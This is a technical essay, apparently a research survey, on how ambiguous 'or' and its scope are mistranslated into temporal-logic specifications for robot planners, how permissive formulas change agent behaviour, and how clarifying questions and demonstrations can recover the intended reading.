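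The benchmark also contains less ambiguity than ordinary English. Bayat and colleagues inspected every paraphrase that all five models had failed on, and rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases. Average success rose by about 9 percentage points without examples in the prompt and 11 with them. Correcting bad paraphrases is reasonable, but if every model chooses a reading other than the reference, the sentence may be ambiguous, and rewriting it removes evidence of that ambiguity.

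### An easy "or" and a hard exception

In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, all six models translated one requirement correctly on all five attempts, although the researchers had rated it hard. The requirement tells a system to keep retrying a failed call set-up until one of several stopping conditions occurs. The researchers attribute the success to the requirement's explicit structure. Another reason may be that p U (q ∨ r) is equivalent to (p U q) ∨ (p U r), so a model gets the same meaning whichever scope it gives "or". Whether "or" rules out "both" also hardly matters, because the retrying ends when the first condition occurs.

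The models did worst on a requirement that allows manual override "except during" two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. Only 17% of the attempts were correct. GPT 5-mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where *a* means that a certain automatic mode is active, *e* and *h* are the two conditions, and *p* means that the system permits override. This permits override when neither condition holds but never forbids it. The missing part is G((e ∨ h) → ¬p). The requirement joins the exceptions with "and", yet either one alone should block the override, so the correct formula needs an "or" that the English doesn't contain.

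Newcomb and Ochoa also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If *c* of *n* attempts were correct, they estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. Suppose a model alternates between two readings of "or" and produces the annotator's reading in two of five attempts. Its pass@1 is 0.4, its pass@3 is 0.9 and its pass@5 is 1. With enough attempts, a model that can't tell which reading the user wants looks perfect.

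Their measure of consistency doesn't reveal such switching either, because it counts equivalent formulas, such as F b ∨ F d and F(b ∨ d), as different answers. GPT 5.2 had the best single-attempt score but the lowest consistency, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different ways.

### Testing the word itself

A direct test would vary only the "or" and observe what the model infers. *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (2024) tests inferences from plain and embedded disjunctions this way, and cites earlier work that used neural sentence encoders to predict the inference from "or" to "not both". Models have changed too much since 2024 for such results to describe current ones. Inference tests also don't show how a model will translate, since it might judge that "Amelia will bring a bouquet or balloons" suggests "not both" and still write ∨ when asked for a formula, which is the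 translation Grice would have chosen.

No one seems to have published a count of how often models confuse inclusive and exclusive "or" when they translate into first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". *FOLIO* would be a natural place to look because it always treats "either … or" as exclusive. This rule affects the answers. For example, one of its templates contains the premise "a is either a C or a P". If another premise is that *a* is a C, then "a is not a P" is true under the rule but unknown if "either … or" is inclusive. A model trained on enough such examples can learn the rule without learning anything about what other people mean by "either".

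But a test based on FOLIO could miss many mistakes. FOLIO scores translations partly by running the formulas through a theorem prover and checking the conclusions. In one story, there are six types of wild turkey, Tom is a wild turkey, and the premises rule out five of the types. The reference formula joins the six types with ∨. A model that wrote "exactly one of the six" would get the same verdict on every conclusion in the story, because with five types ruled out, both formulas leave only the sixth.

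*Controlled Natural Languages and Default Reasoning* uses a restricted English with the same rule for "either" as FOLIO, but other data use the word differently. In Bayat and colleagues' prompt for rewriting robot instructions, one example answer uses "either" for a choice between being in a brown region now and reaching a purple one at some point. Their logic has ∨ but no ⊕, so the formula is presumably brown ∨ F purple, which allows both. In Lang2LTL's data, a prohibition with "either" bans both places, so a model that applied FOLIO's rule could misread it.

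## How a wrong disjunction enlarges what counts as success

A planner or learning agent looks only for traces that its formula accepts. If a translator picks a formula that accepts more traces than the user meant to allow, the user would consider some of them failures. We can count these failures in small examples.

### Counting the extra traces

Suppose that at each step the robot is at the bookshelf, at the desk or in the hall. A three-step run then has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible traces. F b ∨ F d accepts 26 of them, rejecting only the trace that stays in the hall throughout. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 traces that never visit the desk, and one of these never visits the bookshelf either, so 7 visit only the bookshelf. Another 7 visit only the desk, so F b ⊕ F d accepts 14. The other 12 traces that F b ∨ F d accepts visit both places.

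The same argument works for any number of steps *n*.

| Steps | All traces | At least one place | Exactly one place | Both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 3ⁿ | 3ⁿ − 1 | 2(2ⁿ − 1) | 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 |
| 3 | 27 | 26 | 14 | 12 |
| 5 | 243 | 242 | 62 | 180 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 59,048 | 2,046 | 57,002 |

If the user wanted exactly one place visited, just over half of the three-step traces that the inclusive formula accepts match what she meant. At ten steps, 2,046 of the 59,048 accepted traces do, or about 3.5%. The share falls by roughly a third with each further step, because a longer run has more chances to visit the other place.

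Mistakes about scope can enlarge the set just as much. In the last row of the next table, the robot is in region A, B, C or none of them at each step, so there are 4ⁿ traces. The time limit covers the whole trace.

| Instruction | Narrower reading | Wider reading | Accepted at 3 steps | Accepted at 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay at the bookshelf or the desk | G b ∨ G d | G(b ∨ d) | 2 or 8 | 2 or 1,024 |
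| Never visit the bookshelf or the desk | G¬b ∧ G¬d | G¬b ∨ G¬d | 1 or 15 | 1 or 2,047 |
| Reach B or reach C while avoiding A | F(B ∨ C) ∧ G¬A | F B ∨ (F C ∧ G¬A) | 26 or 44 | 59,048 or 990,550 |

About 6% of all ten-step traces satisfy the reading that applies the avoidance to both destinations, while about 94% satisfy the reading that applies it only to C. Most long traces visit B at some point, which is enough to satisfy the C-only reading.

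### Measuring how permissive a formula is

Researchers usually call a wider formula "weaker". *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) defines weakness by the set of traces a formula admits. This definition shows which of two formulas is wider when one set contains the other, but not by how much. Some tools measure the difference by counting traces. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (2021) presents AuRUS, which repairs specifications that no system can meet. AuRUS compares possible repairs by counting how many traces up to a certain length each one preserves and how many it removes. By this measure, changing F b ∨ F d to F b ⊕ F d preserves 14 three-step traces and removes 12.

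Counting is harder for formulas without such a simple structure. Torfah and Zimmermann (2014) prove in *The Complexity of Counting Models of Linear-time Temporal Logic* that the problem is #P-complete if the bound on the length is written in unary, as a row of that many marks. It is then as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For safety formulas, they cite a practical algorithm whose running time grows linearly with the bound but doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Robot commands are usually short, so the doubly exponential growth may be acceptable.

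The count also depends on the length of the run, which is often arbitrary. Finkbeiner and Torfah (2018), in *The Density of Linear-time Properties*, remove this dependence by defining a formula's density as the share of traces that satisfy it as the length grows without limit. They count infinite traces made of a finite beginning and a loop that repeats forever. If the beginning and the loop have *n* steps in total, the loop can start at any of *n* positions. Where it starts doesn't affect which places the robot visits, so the shares for visiting one or both places are the same as for finite traces. The density of the inclusive formula, F b ∨ F d, is therefore 1, and that of the exclusive formula, F b ⊕ F d, is 0.

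Density can't separate the two readings of "always stay at the bookshelf or the desk", because it is 0 for both. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2018), in *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, discuss two measures that can. One is entropy, the rate at which the number of possible beginnings grows. If *N* is the number of *n*-step beginnings that some accepted trace has, and there are three possible locations, entropy is the limit of

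(1/n) log₃ N.

For G(b ∨ d), *N* is 2ⁿ and the entropy is log₃ 2 ≈ 0.63. For G b ∨ G d, *N* is always 2 and the entropy is 0.

Entropy also fails to distinguish the two readings of "settle at the bookshelf or the desk". FG(b ∨ d) and FG b ∨ FG d both have entropy 1, because the robot may wander anywhere before it settles. Cavezza and colleagues prefer the Hausdorff dimension, a measure from fractal geometry that depends only on the freedom that remains in the long run. A robot that has settled under FG(b ∨ d) still has two choices at each step, so the dimension is 0.63. Under FG b ∨ FG d it has only one, so the dimension is 0.

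As Cavezza and colleagues acknowledge, the Hausdorff dimension can give two formulas the same value even when one allows strictly more behaviours. For example, F b ∨ F d allows more than F b ∧ F d, but both have dimension 1 because a robot that has satisfied either formula can do anything afterwards.

*Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* (2018) proposes two distances between STL formulas. The first reflects how much the sets of signals that satisfy each formula overlap, and the second reflects how far one set would have to grow to include the other. The second seems better suited to the instruction about region A, because a path through the middle of A is further from any permitted path than one that clips a corner.

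Counts, densities and dimensions give every trace the same weight. The share of accepted traces is the probability that a robot moving at random would succeed. Planners and learning agents instead look for the best trace, so a single extra trace can change what an agent does even though thousands of others might not.

### The agent takes the shortcut through A

Suppose a robot receives the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A" and takes one step per second. It has three routes:

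- to B through A, in 4 steps
- to C, staying clear of A, in 7 steps
- to B around A, in 9 steps.

Each reading has its own reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards as it processes the trace. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) includes terminal states in its definition, and a run ends when it reaches one.

The machine for the C-only reading starts in a state called "clear". If the robot reaches B or C from there, the machine pays 1 and the run ends. If the robot enters A, the machine moves to a state called "crossed" and pays nothing. From "crossed", reaching B still pays 1 and ends the run, but reaching C pays nothing. The machine for the stricter reading differs in one respect: entering A leads to a terminal state that pays nothing. (Both machines end the run on arrival, so they don't check whether the robot enters A during the rest of the ten seconds.)

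Toro Icarte and colleagues use the stricter kind of machine in an example where a robot delivers coffee in an office with fragile decorations. Stepping on a decoration ends the run without a reward.

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 after *n* steps is worth 0.9ⁿ.

| Route | Steps | Value under the C-only reading | Value under the stricter reading |
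|---|---|---|---|
| B through A | 4 | 0.656 | 0 |
| C, clear of A | 7 | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| B around A | 9 | 0.387 | 0.387 |

An optimal agent crosses A under the C-only reading and goes to C under the stricter one. Toro Icarte and colleagues do not discount a reward received on the first step, which changes the values to 0.729, 0.531 and 0.430 but not their order. Any discount factor between 0 and 1 gives the same order because the quickest route always has the highest value.

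The agent would even accept some danger to itself. If crossing A disables the robot with probability *p*, the route through A is worth 0.656(1 − p), which exceeds 0.478 when *p* is below about 0.27. If the danger in A is to someone else, such as a person working there, the reward doesn't reflect it.

Better learning methods don't help. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that one of their algorithms converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every situation often enough. With the C-only machine, the optimal policy is to cross A, so an agent that explores this much will eventually learn to cross it.

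Discounting can also make an agent favour speed over the probability of satisfying the formula. *DeepLTL* (2024) gives an example in which one action always leads to success and another fails 1% of the time, yet ordinary discounting gives the higher value to the action that can fail. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) corrects this by not discounting the time between visits to accepting states. In the example with region A, all three routes would then have the same value under the C-only reading. The agent would no longer have a reason to cross A, but it would still have no reason to avoid it, because eventual discounting makes an agent more faithful to its formula without correcting errors in the formula.

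### A wider formula never lowers the best reward

Sometimes the user wants the extra traces. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that has to build a bridge in a Minecraft-like game. It can make an iron bridge from wood and iron in a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. If the reward machine comes only from a plan for the iron bridge, the agent has to look for iron even when there is grass next to it. Varricchione and colleagues instead build the machine from every plan that reaches the goal. They prove that the best achievable reward is then at least as high as with a machine built from any one plan, and their agents also earned more reward in experiments on three tasks.

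The inequality holds whether or not the additional plans are legitimate, because adding plans can't lower the maximum. In the game, the extra freedom does no harm because both options are bridges. The C-only reading also raises the best reward, from 0.478 to 0.656, but it does so by allowing something the user may have meant to forbid. Someone who chose between the two formulas by the agent's reward would pick the wrong one.

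### Robustness ignores the alternative that failed

An STL planner can make the same mistake without discounting, because the robustness of φ ∨ ψ is the larger of the robustness values of φ and ψ. The next table gives invented but plausible distances in metres. A positive value for F B means the robot gets that far inside B, and a positive value for G¬A means it always stays at least that far outside A.

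| Route | F B | F C | G¬A | C-only reading | Stricter reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B through A | 0.8 | −6 | −1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| C, clear of A | −5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B around A | 0.8 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

For the route through A, the C-only reading gives max(0.8, min(−6, −1)) = 0.8. The violation, recorded as −1, does not affect this result, and would not even if the robot went ten metres into A. The stricter reading gives min(max(0.8, −6), −1) = −1.

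Under the C-only reading, the two routes to B are tied, and a planner that also tries to save time or energy will take the shorter one, through A. Fushimi and colleagues point out that a planner with this formula may accept a path through A, which satisfies the formula but may not be what the user intended.

### Why nobody notices

Ma and colleagues call a well-formed but wrong formula a "silent failure". The C-only formula is a good example because it passes every routine check between the sentence and the finished run.

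A formula that misreads "or" can still parse, be satisfied by some traces and be violated by others, and NeuroNL2LTL's filter tests only these three things. Among that system's wrong translations, Quansah and Bonnah found that 8.7% failed to parse, 12.3% were contradictions, 7.4% were true of every trace, and the remaining 71.6% passed. Using the same checks as rewards in training raised the share of correct translations from 18.2% to 27.8%. But two readings of "or" that both pass earn the same reward from these checks, so that reward doesn't train the model to prefer the one the user meant.

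The planner then finds a route that satisfies the formula. Liu and colleagues mention strong soundness guarantees as an advantage of planning with LTL, but these guarantee only that the plan satisfies the formula, not that it satisfies the original sentence. During the run, a monitor for F B ∨ (F C ∧ G¬A) outputs "inconclusive" while the robot is crossing A and "true" when it reaches B. A monitor for the stricter formula would have output "false" when the robot entered A. But the monitor normally gets its formula from the same translation as the planner, so its formula contains the same error.

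Having a person read the formula before the run is a weak safeguard. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people sets of signal temporal logic constraints for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. Participants judged whether the constraints would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task, and on average they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the constraints, which made them more accurate on valid specifications and less accurate on invalid ones. Participants who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. The experiment didn't test disjunctions in particular, but a bias towards approval would make people more likely to accept a formula that is too permissive.

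Overly permissive formulas occur in translation tests. For example, the manual-override formula from Newcomb and Ochoa's test never forbids an override.

### Errors in the other direction

A wrong formula can also be too narrow. If the user is happy for the robot to visit both places and the translator writes F b ⊕ F d, visiting both counts as a failure. If any of three backup power supplies will do at each moment and the translator writes G a ∨ G b ∨ G c, switching from one supply to another counts as a violation.

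A formula that is too wide makes the monitor report some false successes but no false failures, and one that is too narrow does the reverse. False failures are easier to notice, because the planner reports that the task is impossible or the robot stops, and somebody asks why. A formula that is too narrow could still go unnoticed if it only makes the robot slower. For example, if the user wanted A avoided only on the way to C and the translator applied the condition to both destinations, the robot takes seven steps instead of four. This wastes time but is usually less serious than a false success.

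It is not always obvious whether a change to a formula lets more or fewer runs satisfy it. *ReasonSTL* (2026) describes a reference formula that replaced a radius around a target point with a much narrower box, which shrinks the set of successful runs. It also reports models that translated "current above 75" as the moment when the current *rises* above 75. Rising above 75 is a stronger condition than being above 75, but it is in the "if" part of the requirement, so the requirement applies less often and more runs satisfy the formula. For example, if the current stays above 75 throughout a run, the mistranslated formula requires nothing.

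### When "not both" changes nothing

Confusing inclusive with exclusive "or" adds 57,002 traces at ten steps, far more than the 1,022 that G(b ∨ d) adds to G b ∨ G d. In practice it is often harmless. Suppose that:

- the robot can't be at the bookshelf and the desk at the same time
- the run ends as soon as the robot reaches either place.

The run ends as soon as the robot reaches the bookshelf or the desk, so it never visits both. In a run of at most three steps, the robot can succeed in six ways, by reaching either place at the first, second or third step. F b ∨ F d and F b ⊕ F d both accept all six. They differ only on the 12 traces that visit both places, which never occur because the run ends at the first visit. A policy's reward is therefore the same under both formulas, and so is the best policy.

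If the agent decides for itself when to stop, we also need a penalty for each step, based on something like the time or battery it uses. Otherwise the agent has no reason to stop after the first visit and might go on to the other place.

These conditions don't protect against errors of scope. The robot that crosses A does so before it reaches B, so ending the run when it arrives at B is too late to prevent the crossing. The instruction "Always stay at the bookshelf or the desk" is ongoing, so there is no moment of success at which to end the run.

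### When it does matter

Whether "or" is inclusive or exclusive starts to matter when an action's effects outlast the run, its result arrives late, or more than one agent is involved. The following cases are hypothetical.

A user tells an assistant, "Order the part from supplier X or supplier Y." The assistant orders from X, but the connection drops before a confirmation arrives, so it tries Y. Y confirms, which makes the formula F x ∨ F y true and ends the run. An hour later, X confirms as well, and the user has paid for two parts. Writing F x ⊕ F y would not be enough to catch this, because the monitor stopped when Y confirmed. The trace also has to continue until the suppliers have answered every open order.

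**Bookings.** For "Book the train or the plane", the inclusive formula can make it worthwhile to book both. Suppose that each booking succeeds with probability 0.8, independently of the other, that an answer takes five steps, and that the discount factor is 0.9. If *t* and *p* stand for a confirmed train and a confirmed plane, the expected rewards are:

| Strategy | F t ∨ F p | F t ⊕ F p |
|---|---|---|
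| Request both at once | 0.567 | 0.189 |
| Request one, then the other only if the first fails | 0.528 | 0.528 |
| Request one only | 0.472 | 0.472 |

For example, requesting both at once gives at least one booking with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, which is worth 0.96 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.567. It gives exactly one with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which is worth 0.189. An agent with the inclusive formula therefore requests both at once and ends up with two bookings 64% of the time. With the exclusive formula, it waits for the first answer. A charge for each booking could also discourage the agent from requesting both, but someone would have to add it to the reward, since neither formula includes money.

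If two robots receive the instruction "go to the bookshelf or the desk", one may go to each place. Each robot's own trace then satisfies F b ⊕ F d. But if *b* and *d* mean that *some* robot is at the bookshelf or the desk, respectively, the joint trace could be ∅ {b, d}, which violates the formula, because the robots can be at different places at the same time. A user who wants only one of the places visited needs a formula about the whole team, and the robots have to agree on which place to visit before they set out.

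## Finding the intended reading before execution

One question before the run could settle whether the robot may cross A on its way to B. To ask it, a program must first detect the ambiguity, then word the question so that the answer identifies a single formula.

### From a sentence to a question

The procedure has six steps:

1. Generate candidate formulas for the sentence.
2. Merge candidates that accept the same traces.
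3. Test whether any remaining formula implies another.
4. Find a distinguishing trace, which some candidates accept and others reject.
5. Show the trace to the user and ask whether it would count as success.
6. Discard the formulas that disagree with the answer, and return to step 4 if more than one is left.

"Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A" has two candidates:

- **Avoidance covers only C:** F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)
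- **Avoidance covers both:** F[0,10](B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

The stricter formula, in which avoidance covers both B and C, implies the C-only formula, so a trace that distinguishes them must satisfy the C-only formula and violate the stricter one. In any such trace, the robot enters A and reaches B within ten seconds. Because the trace satisfies the C-only formula, the robot reaches B or C in time, so it can violate the stricter formula only by entering A. Once it has entered A, visiting C can no longer satisfy the C-only formula, so it must reach B.

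Not every trace of this kind makes a good question. If the robot reaches B at second 4 and wanders into A at second 6, a user may approve because she thinks the errand ended at B. The program would wrongly conclude that the robot may cross A on the way. A trace that enters A at second 2 and reaches B at second 4 avoids this problem:

∅ ∅ {A} ∅ {B}

If the user approves, only the C-only formula remains, and if she objects, only the stricter one does. But she might object and mean ¬A U[0,10] (B ∨ C), which lifts the restriction on A once B or C is reached. The procedure can't find that reading unless step 1 produced it.

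The search should also be limited to runs the robot can physically perform. If no route both crosses A and reaches B within ten seconds, the two formulas give the same result on every possible run, so the program doesn't need to ask which was meant. Similarly, it doesn't need to ask whether F(b ⊕ d) or F(b ∨ d) was meant if the robot can't be at the bookshelf and the desk at once.

### What one answer is worth

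Entropy measures the uncertainty between readings in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With the parser's scores of 0.677 and 0.323, it is

H = −0.677 log₂ 0.677 − 0.323 log₂ 0.323 ≈ 0.91 bits.

A reliable answer leaves one reading and no uncertainty, so it is worth all 0.91 bits.

With more candidates, the program has to choose which question to ask. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for database queries by picking the question that reduces entropy most on average. In its example, "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales" has four candidate queries with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Asking whether to include the marketing department separates one candidate from the other three and gains 0.722 bits. Asking about the date splits the probability 0.6 to 0.4 and gains 0.971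 bits.

The same calculation applies to the instruction to reach B and then C or D while avoiding A, which has five readings. The program can first show a robot that reaches B, crosses A and then reaches C. The two readings in which avoidance covers only D accept this trace, and the other three reject it. By the parser's scores, the accepting readings have a combined probability of 0.484, so the answer gives almost one bit of information. A second question can show a robot that goes straight to D without visiting B, to find out whether D is an alternative to C alone or to the whole sequence. If two readings still remain, a third question can show the robot crossing A before it reaches B, so nobody has to read the five formulas to choose between them.

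### Learning from one demonstration

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LtlTalk, a tool that implements this procedure. The user types a command for a robot in a simulated grid world. If LtlTalk can't parse the command, the user demonstrates the task once by steering the robot.

LtlTalk turns the demonstration into several examples. It assumes the user stopped as soon as the task was complete, so every shorter beginning of the trace counts as a failure. It also assumes the user did no unnecessary work, so picking up fewer items than in the demonstration counts as a failure. A solver then searches for short formulas that fit all the examples, favouring those whose operators and propositions match words in the command.

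In the main LtlTalk example, the user types "take one red item from 7,4" and demonstrates it. LtlTalk proposes four possible tasks: pick one red item there, pick one item of any colour, pick every red item, or cross a wet tile before picking every red item. It first shows the robot taking a green triangle, and the user's rejection eliminates "any colour". It then shows the robot taking one of two red items without crossing a wet tile. The user accepts this, which leaves only "one red item".

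To find each trace, LtlTalk takes the two highest-ranked candidates, φ and ψ, and looks for one that satisfies

(φ ∧ ¬ψ) ∨ (¬φ ∧ ψ)

along with the rules of the grid world. It prefers short traces and simple worlds, so that the user can judge them easily. Gavran and colleagues report that most of their tasks needed one demonstration, fewer than four interactions and less than 20 seconds.

A demonstration does little to show which meaning of "or" the user intended. If she types "go to the bookshelf or the desk" and drives to the desk, the trace ∅ {d} fits F d, F b ∨ F d and F b ⊕ F d. If she happens to pass the bookshelf on the way, the demonstration eliminates both readings of "or". Under LtlTalk's first assumption, the visit to the bookshelf alone counts as a failure, which rules out F b ∨ F d. The full demonstration visits both places, which rules out F b ⊕ F d. The follow-up questions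 can't recover either formula.

The tool also assumes that a finite run can complete the task, whatever happens afterwards. This suits most errands but excludes F b ⊕ F d on infinite traces, because no finite run can confirm that formula. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language* (2022) extends the approach to STL, again combining a description, a few demonstrations and questions.

### ClarifySTL asks in words

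Most users would rather answer a question than steer a robot around a grid. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage system that questions the user before translating a requirement into STL.

In the first stage of ClarifySTL, a fine-tuned language model checks the requirement for missing times, numbers and logical conditions, and a second model generates questions about whatever is missing. For example, if the requirement is that a signal "will decrease", the user is asked by how much.

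In the second stage, a classifier decides whether the requirement is ambiguous. If it is, a language model translates the requirement several times, turns each formula back into English and compares the versions to find where they disagree. ClarifySTL then asks about that part and rewrites the requirement using the answer. Both stages repeat until their detectors find nothing more to ask about.

ClarifySTL samples its candidates at a temperature of 0.9, while nl2spec uses 0.2. The higher temperature makes a less likely reading easier to find. If a model gives two readings probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, three samples at 0.9 will all produce the more likely reading only about 56% of the time.

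To train and test the detectors, Fang and colleagues built AmbiEval, a set of 9,200 requirements. They had GPT-4o introduce defects into requirements from two existing datasets, DeepSTL and STL-DivEn. The set has 6,000 items for missing information and 3,200 for ambiguity. The table shows results for the ambiguity stage.

| Task on AmbiEval | ClarifySTL | GPT-4o with a general prompt | Non-expert users |
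|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting ambiguity (accuracy) | 93.1% | 54.9% | 72.0% |
| Asking about the right part | 94.6% | 45.6% | 76.6% |

The "non-expert users" were computer science students with some training in STL. GPT-4o's score rose from 45.6% to 67.1% when it compared the candidate formulas, and to 94.6% when it compared their English versions, as ClarifySTL does.

The questions also led to better formulas. ClarifySTL's formula accuracy was 67.12% on DeepSTL and 70.74% on STL-DivEn, compared with 52.81% and 57.24% for the best earlier system. The gains in the paper's abstract differ slightly from those in its results table. Formula accuracy is the share of symbols that match the reference position by position, so a translator that wrote G(b ∧ d) for G(b ∨ d) would get only one symbol wrong. In a separate test on sampled signals, ClarifySTL's verdicts matched the reference's on 82.7% and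 84.9% of the signals.

None of ClarifySTL's categories is specifically about "or". The category for logical conditions includes requirements from which GPT-4o deleted or blurred a connective such as "or", but not those in which an intact "or" has two readings. The ambiguity categories are unclear references, such as "it", and a broad class of semantic ambiguity. That class could include the scope of "or", but the published example concerns when a 30-second period begins. The unambiguous training examples come from the original datasets, so an ordinary "or" in one of them trains the classifier to treat the requirement as needing no clarification.

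Asking the right question doesn't guarantee the right formula either. In the worked example, a signal x₁ may exceed 0.2 at some time between 10 and 150 seconds, and the user explains that the next 30 seconds start when it first does so. ClarifySTL rewrites the sentence correctly but then produces

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5).

The 30 seconds in this formula start at time 0. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100, the formula still checks x₂ only from second 0 to second 30. Showing the user a trace that the final formula accepts could have exposed the mistake.

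*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) requires a clarification to have one answer and to stay faithful to the original question. It treats different wordings with the same answer as equivalent. For the instruction about A, "reach B or C, and stay out of A whichever you choose" meets these conditions, but "reach B or C and remember to avoid A" leaves the scope open. In the paper's method for question answering and database queries, a model states an interpretation in words, and the method then checks whether answering that wording returns the original answer. A translator could run the same kind of check with formulas. The paper also distinguishes the interpretations a question has from those a particular model knows, so a model's failure to find a second reading is weak evidence that none exists.

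### How well people judge formulas and traces

Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing users trajectories for each candidate, but they haven't tested how well users would judge them. *Little Tricky Logic* gives some idea of how well they might. It tested 57 students, then 29 researchers who had used LTL, then another 11 students.

| Task | First student group | Researchers | Second student group |
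|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Say whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% wrong | 3% wrong | 14% wrong |

The last row counts only mistakes that the study linked to a particular misconception, so the full error rates may be higher. Even so, the figures are a reason to show people traces rather than ask them to write or edit formulas, which nl2spec's editing loop may require. Of the 82 mistakes about traces, 40 came from confusing U with weak until.

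The way a program displays a trace also matters. The first student group saw traces as rows of letters in curly brackets, and this notation caused identifiable confusion in 13 responses. The later groups saw pictures. A robot's user should probably see a route on a map instead of ∅ ∅ {A} ∅ {B}.

These participants judged traces against somebody else's formula. A user judging whether a route is acceptable only needs to know what she wants, which should be easier. But she may still approve too readily, as participants in Siu and colleagues' study tended to do with whole specifications. When the researchers reanalysed the trace data from *Little Tricky Logic*, correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones except in one case, which involved traces that violated the formula.

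The route through A is this kind of trace if the user meant the stricter reading. Suppose that users who mean the stricter reading approve the route by mistake 20% of the time, and users who mean the C-only reading always approve it. The answer is then worth about 0.59 bits instead of 0.91. After an approval, the probability that the user wanted A avoided is

(0.323 × 0.2) / (0.323 × 0.2 + 0.677) ≈ 0.087.

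If A contains people, 9% is too high to proceed without a second check. The program could show the route through A next to one that avoids it and ask whether *both* are acceptable, which draws attention to the difference.

### When there is nobody to ask

If each reading implies the next, the robot can satisfy them all by following the strongest. For the instruction about A, it would go to C or take the longer way to B.

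None of the five readings of the instruction about B, C and D is stronger than all the others, but the robot may still be able to satisfy all five by reaching B within ten seconds and C within another fifteen while staying out of A. A planner can look for such a route by joining the candidates with ∧. This fails if no route satisfies the joint formula, or if the list includes a strong reading that the user is unlikely to mean. For "Do not enter the lab unless the light is green", the biconditional G(lab ↔ green) is stronger than G(lab → green), and a robot that followed it would enter the lab every time the light turned green. Choosing the stronger formula is a good way to be cautious only when it adds a prohibition rather than a task.

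A planner can also weight the formulas by their probabilities, an approach that Shah and colleagues call planning with uncertain specifications. For each route, the planner multiplies the value under each reading by that reading's probability and adds the results. The table uses the three routes and discounted values from the previous section.

| Route | C-only reading | Stricter reading | Expected value |
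|---|---|---|---|
| B through A | 0.656 | 0 | 0.444 |
| C, clear of A | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 |
| B around A | 0.387 | 0.387 | 0.387 |

The robot goes to C, even though the more probable formula on its own would send it through A. But the margin is small, and the robot would go through A if the C-only reading had a probability above about 0.73. When the sentence gives B and C their own time limits, the parser raises that reading's score to 0.863, so the robot would cross A. A small change of wording shouldn't determine whether it does. Heavily penalizing routes that violate a plausible safety condition would make the choice less sensitive to the scores.

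A language model could answer the questions in place of the user. *Learning Automata from Demonstrations, Examples, and Natural Language* uses a language model to judge whether particular traces belong to a task, and combines its answers with expert demonstrations. This reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but when an "or" is ambiguous, the model may answer according to its own default reading. If the same model also translated the sentence, its agreement with the translation is little evidence that the user meant that reading.

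### Parts of a formula that never matter

Vacuity checking, a technique from program verification, looks for parts of a formula that never affect the verdict. The simplest test replaces a part with "true" or "false" and checks whether the formula still accepts the same traces. In

(F b ∨ F d) ∧ G¬d,

replacing F d with "false" changes nothing, so the user's offer of the desk has no effect. The same test catches an "unless" that another rule has made pointless.

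The check has to cover every run the robot could make, because one option in an ordinary choice may make no difference on a particular run. For example, if the robot goes only to the bookshelf, F b ∨ F d is true with or without F d.

Checking every run doesn't reveal that the C-only formula may be a misreading. Its condition G[0,10] ¬A has some effect, because replacing it with "true" would let the robot cross A and succeed by reaching C. If C is closed, however, the formula reduces to F[0,10] B, and the check shows that "avoiding A" no longer has any effect.

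Checking the planned route can also help here, though it would raise too many alarms as a general test. If the planner proposes to reach B through A, the formula is true with or without the avoidance condition. But the user mentioned avoiding A, so there is good reason to ask before the robot moves.

### Wording that leaves less to ask

A user can prevent some of these questions by phrasing the instruction differently.

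| Wording | Formula | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to the bookshelf or the desk, or both" | F b ∨ F d | visiting both is allowed |
| "Go to the bookshelf or the desk, but not both" | F b ⊕ F d | visiting both is forbidden |
| "Stay at the bookshelf or the desk; you may move between them" | G(b ∨ d) | the robot may switch |
| "Choose the bookshelf or the desk and stay there throughout" | G b ∨ G d | the robot may not switch |

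"But not both" does not specify how long the robot must avoid the second place after visiting the first. If the robot may visit the other place later, "but not both on this trip" is better. With three or more alternatives, "exactly one of" is safer than "one of", and "at least one of" makes the inclusive reading explicit.

Brackets settle scope in writing, but people can't easily speak them. A list does the same job:

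Within 10 seconds, do at least one of the following:

- reach B
- reach C while avoiding A.

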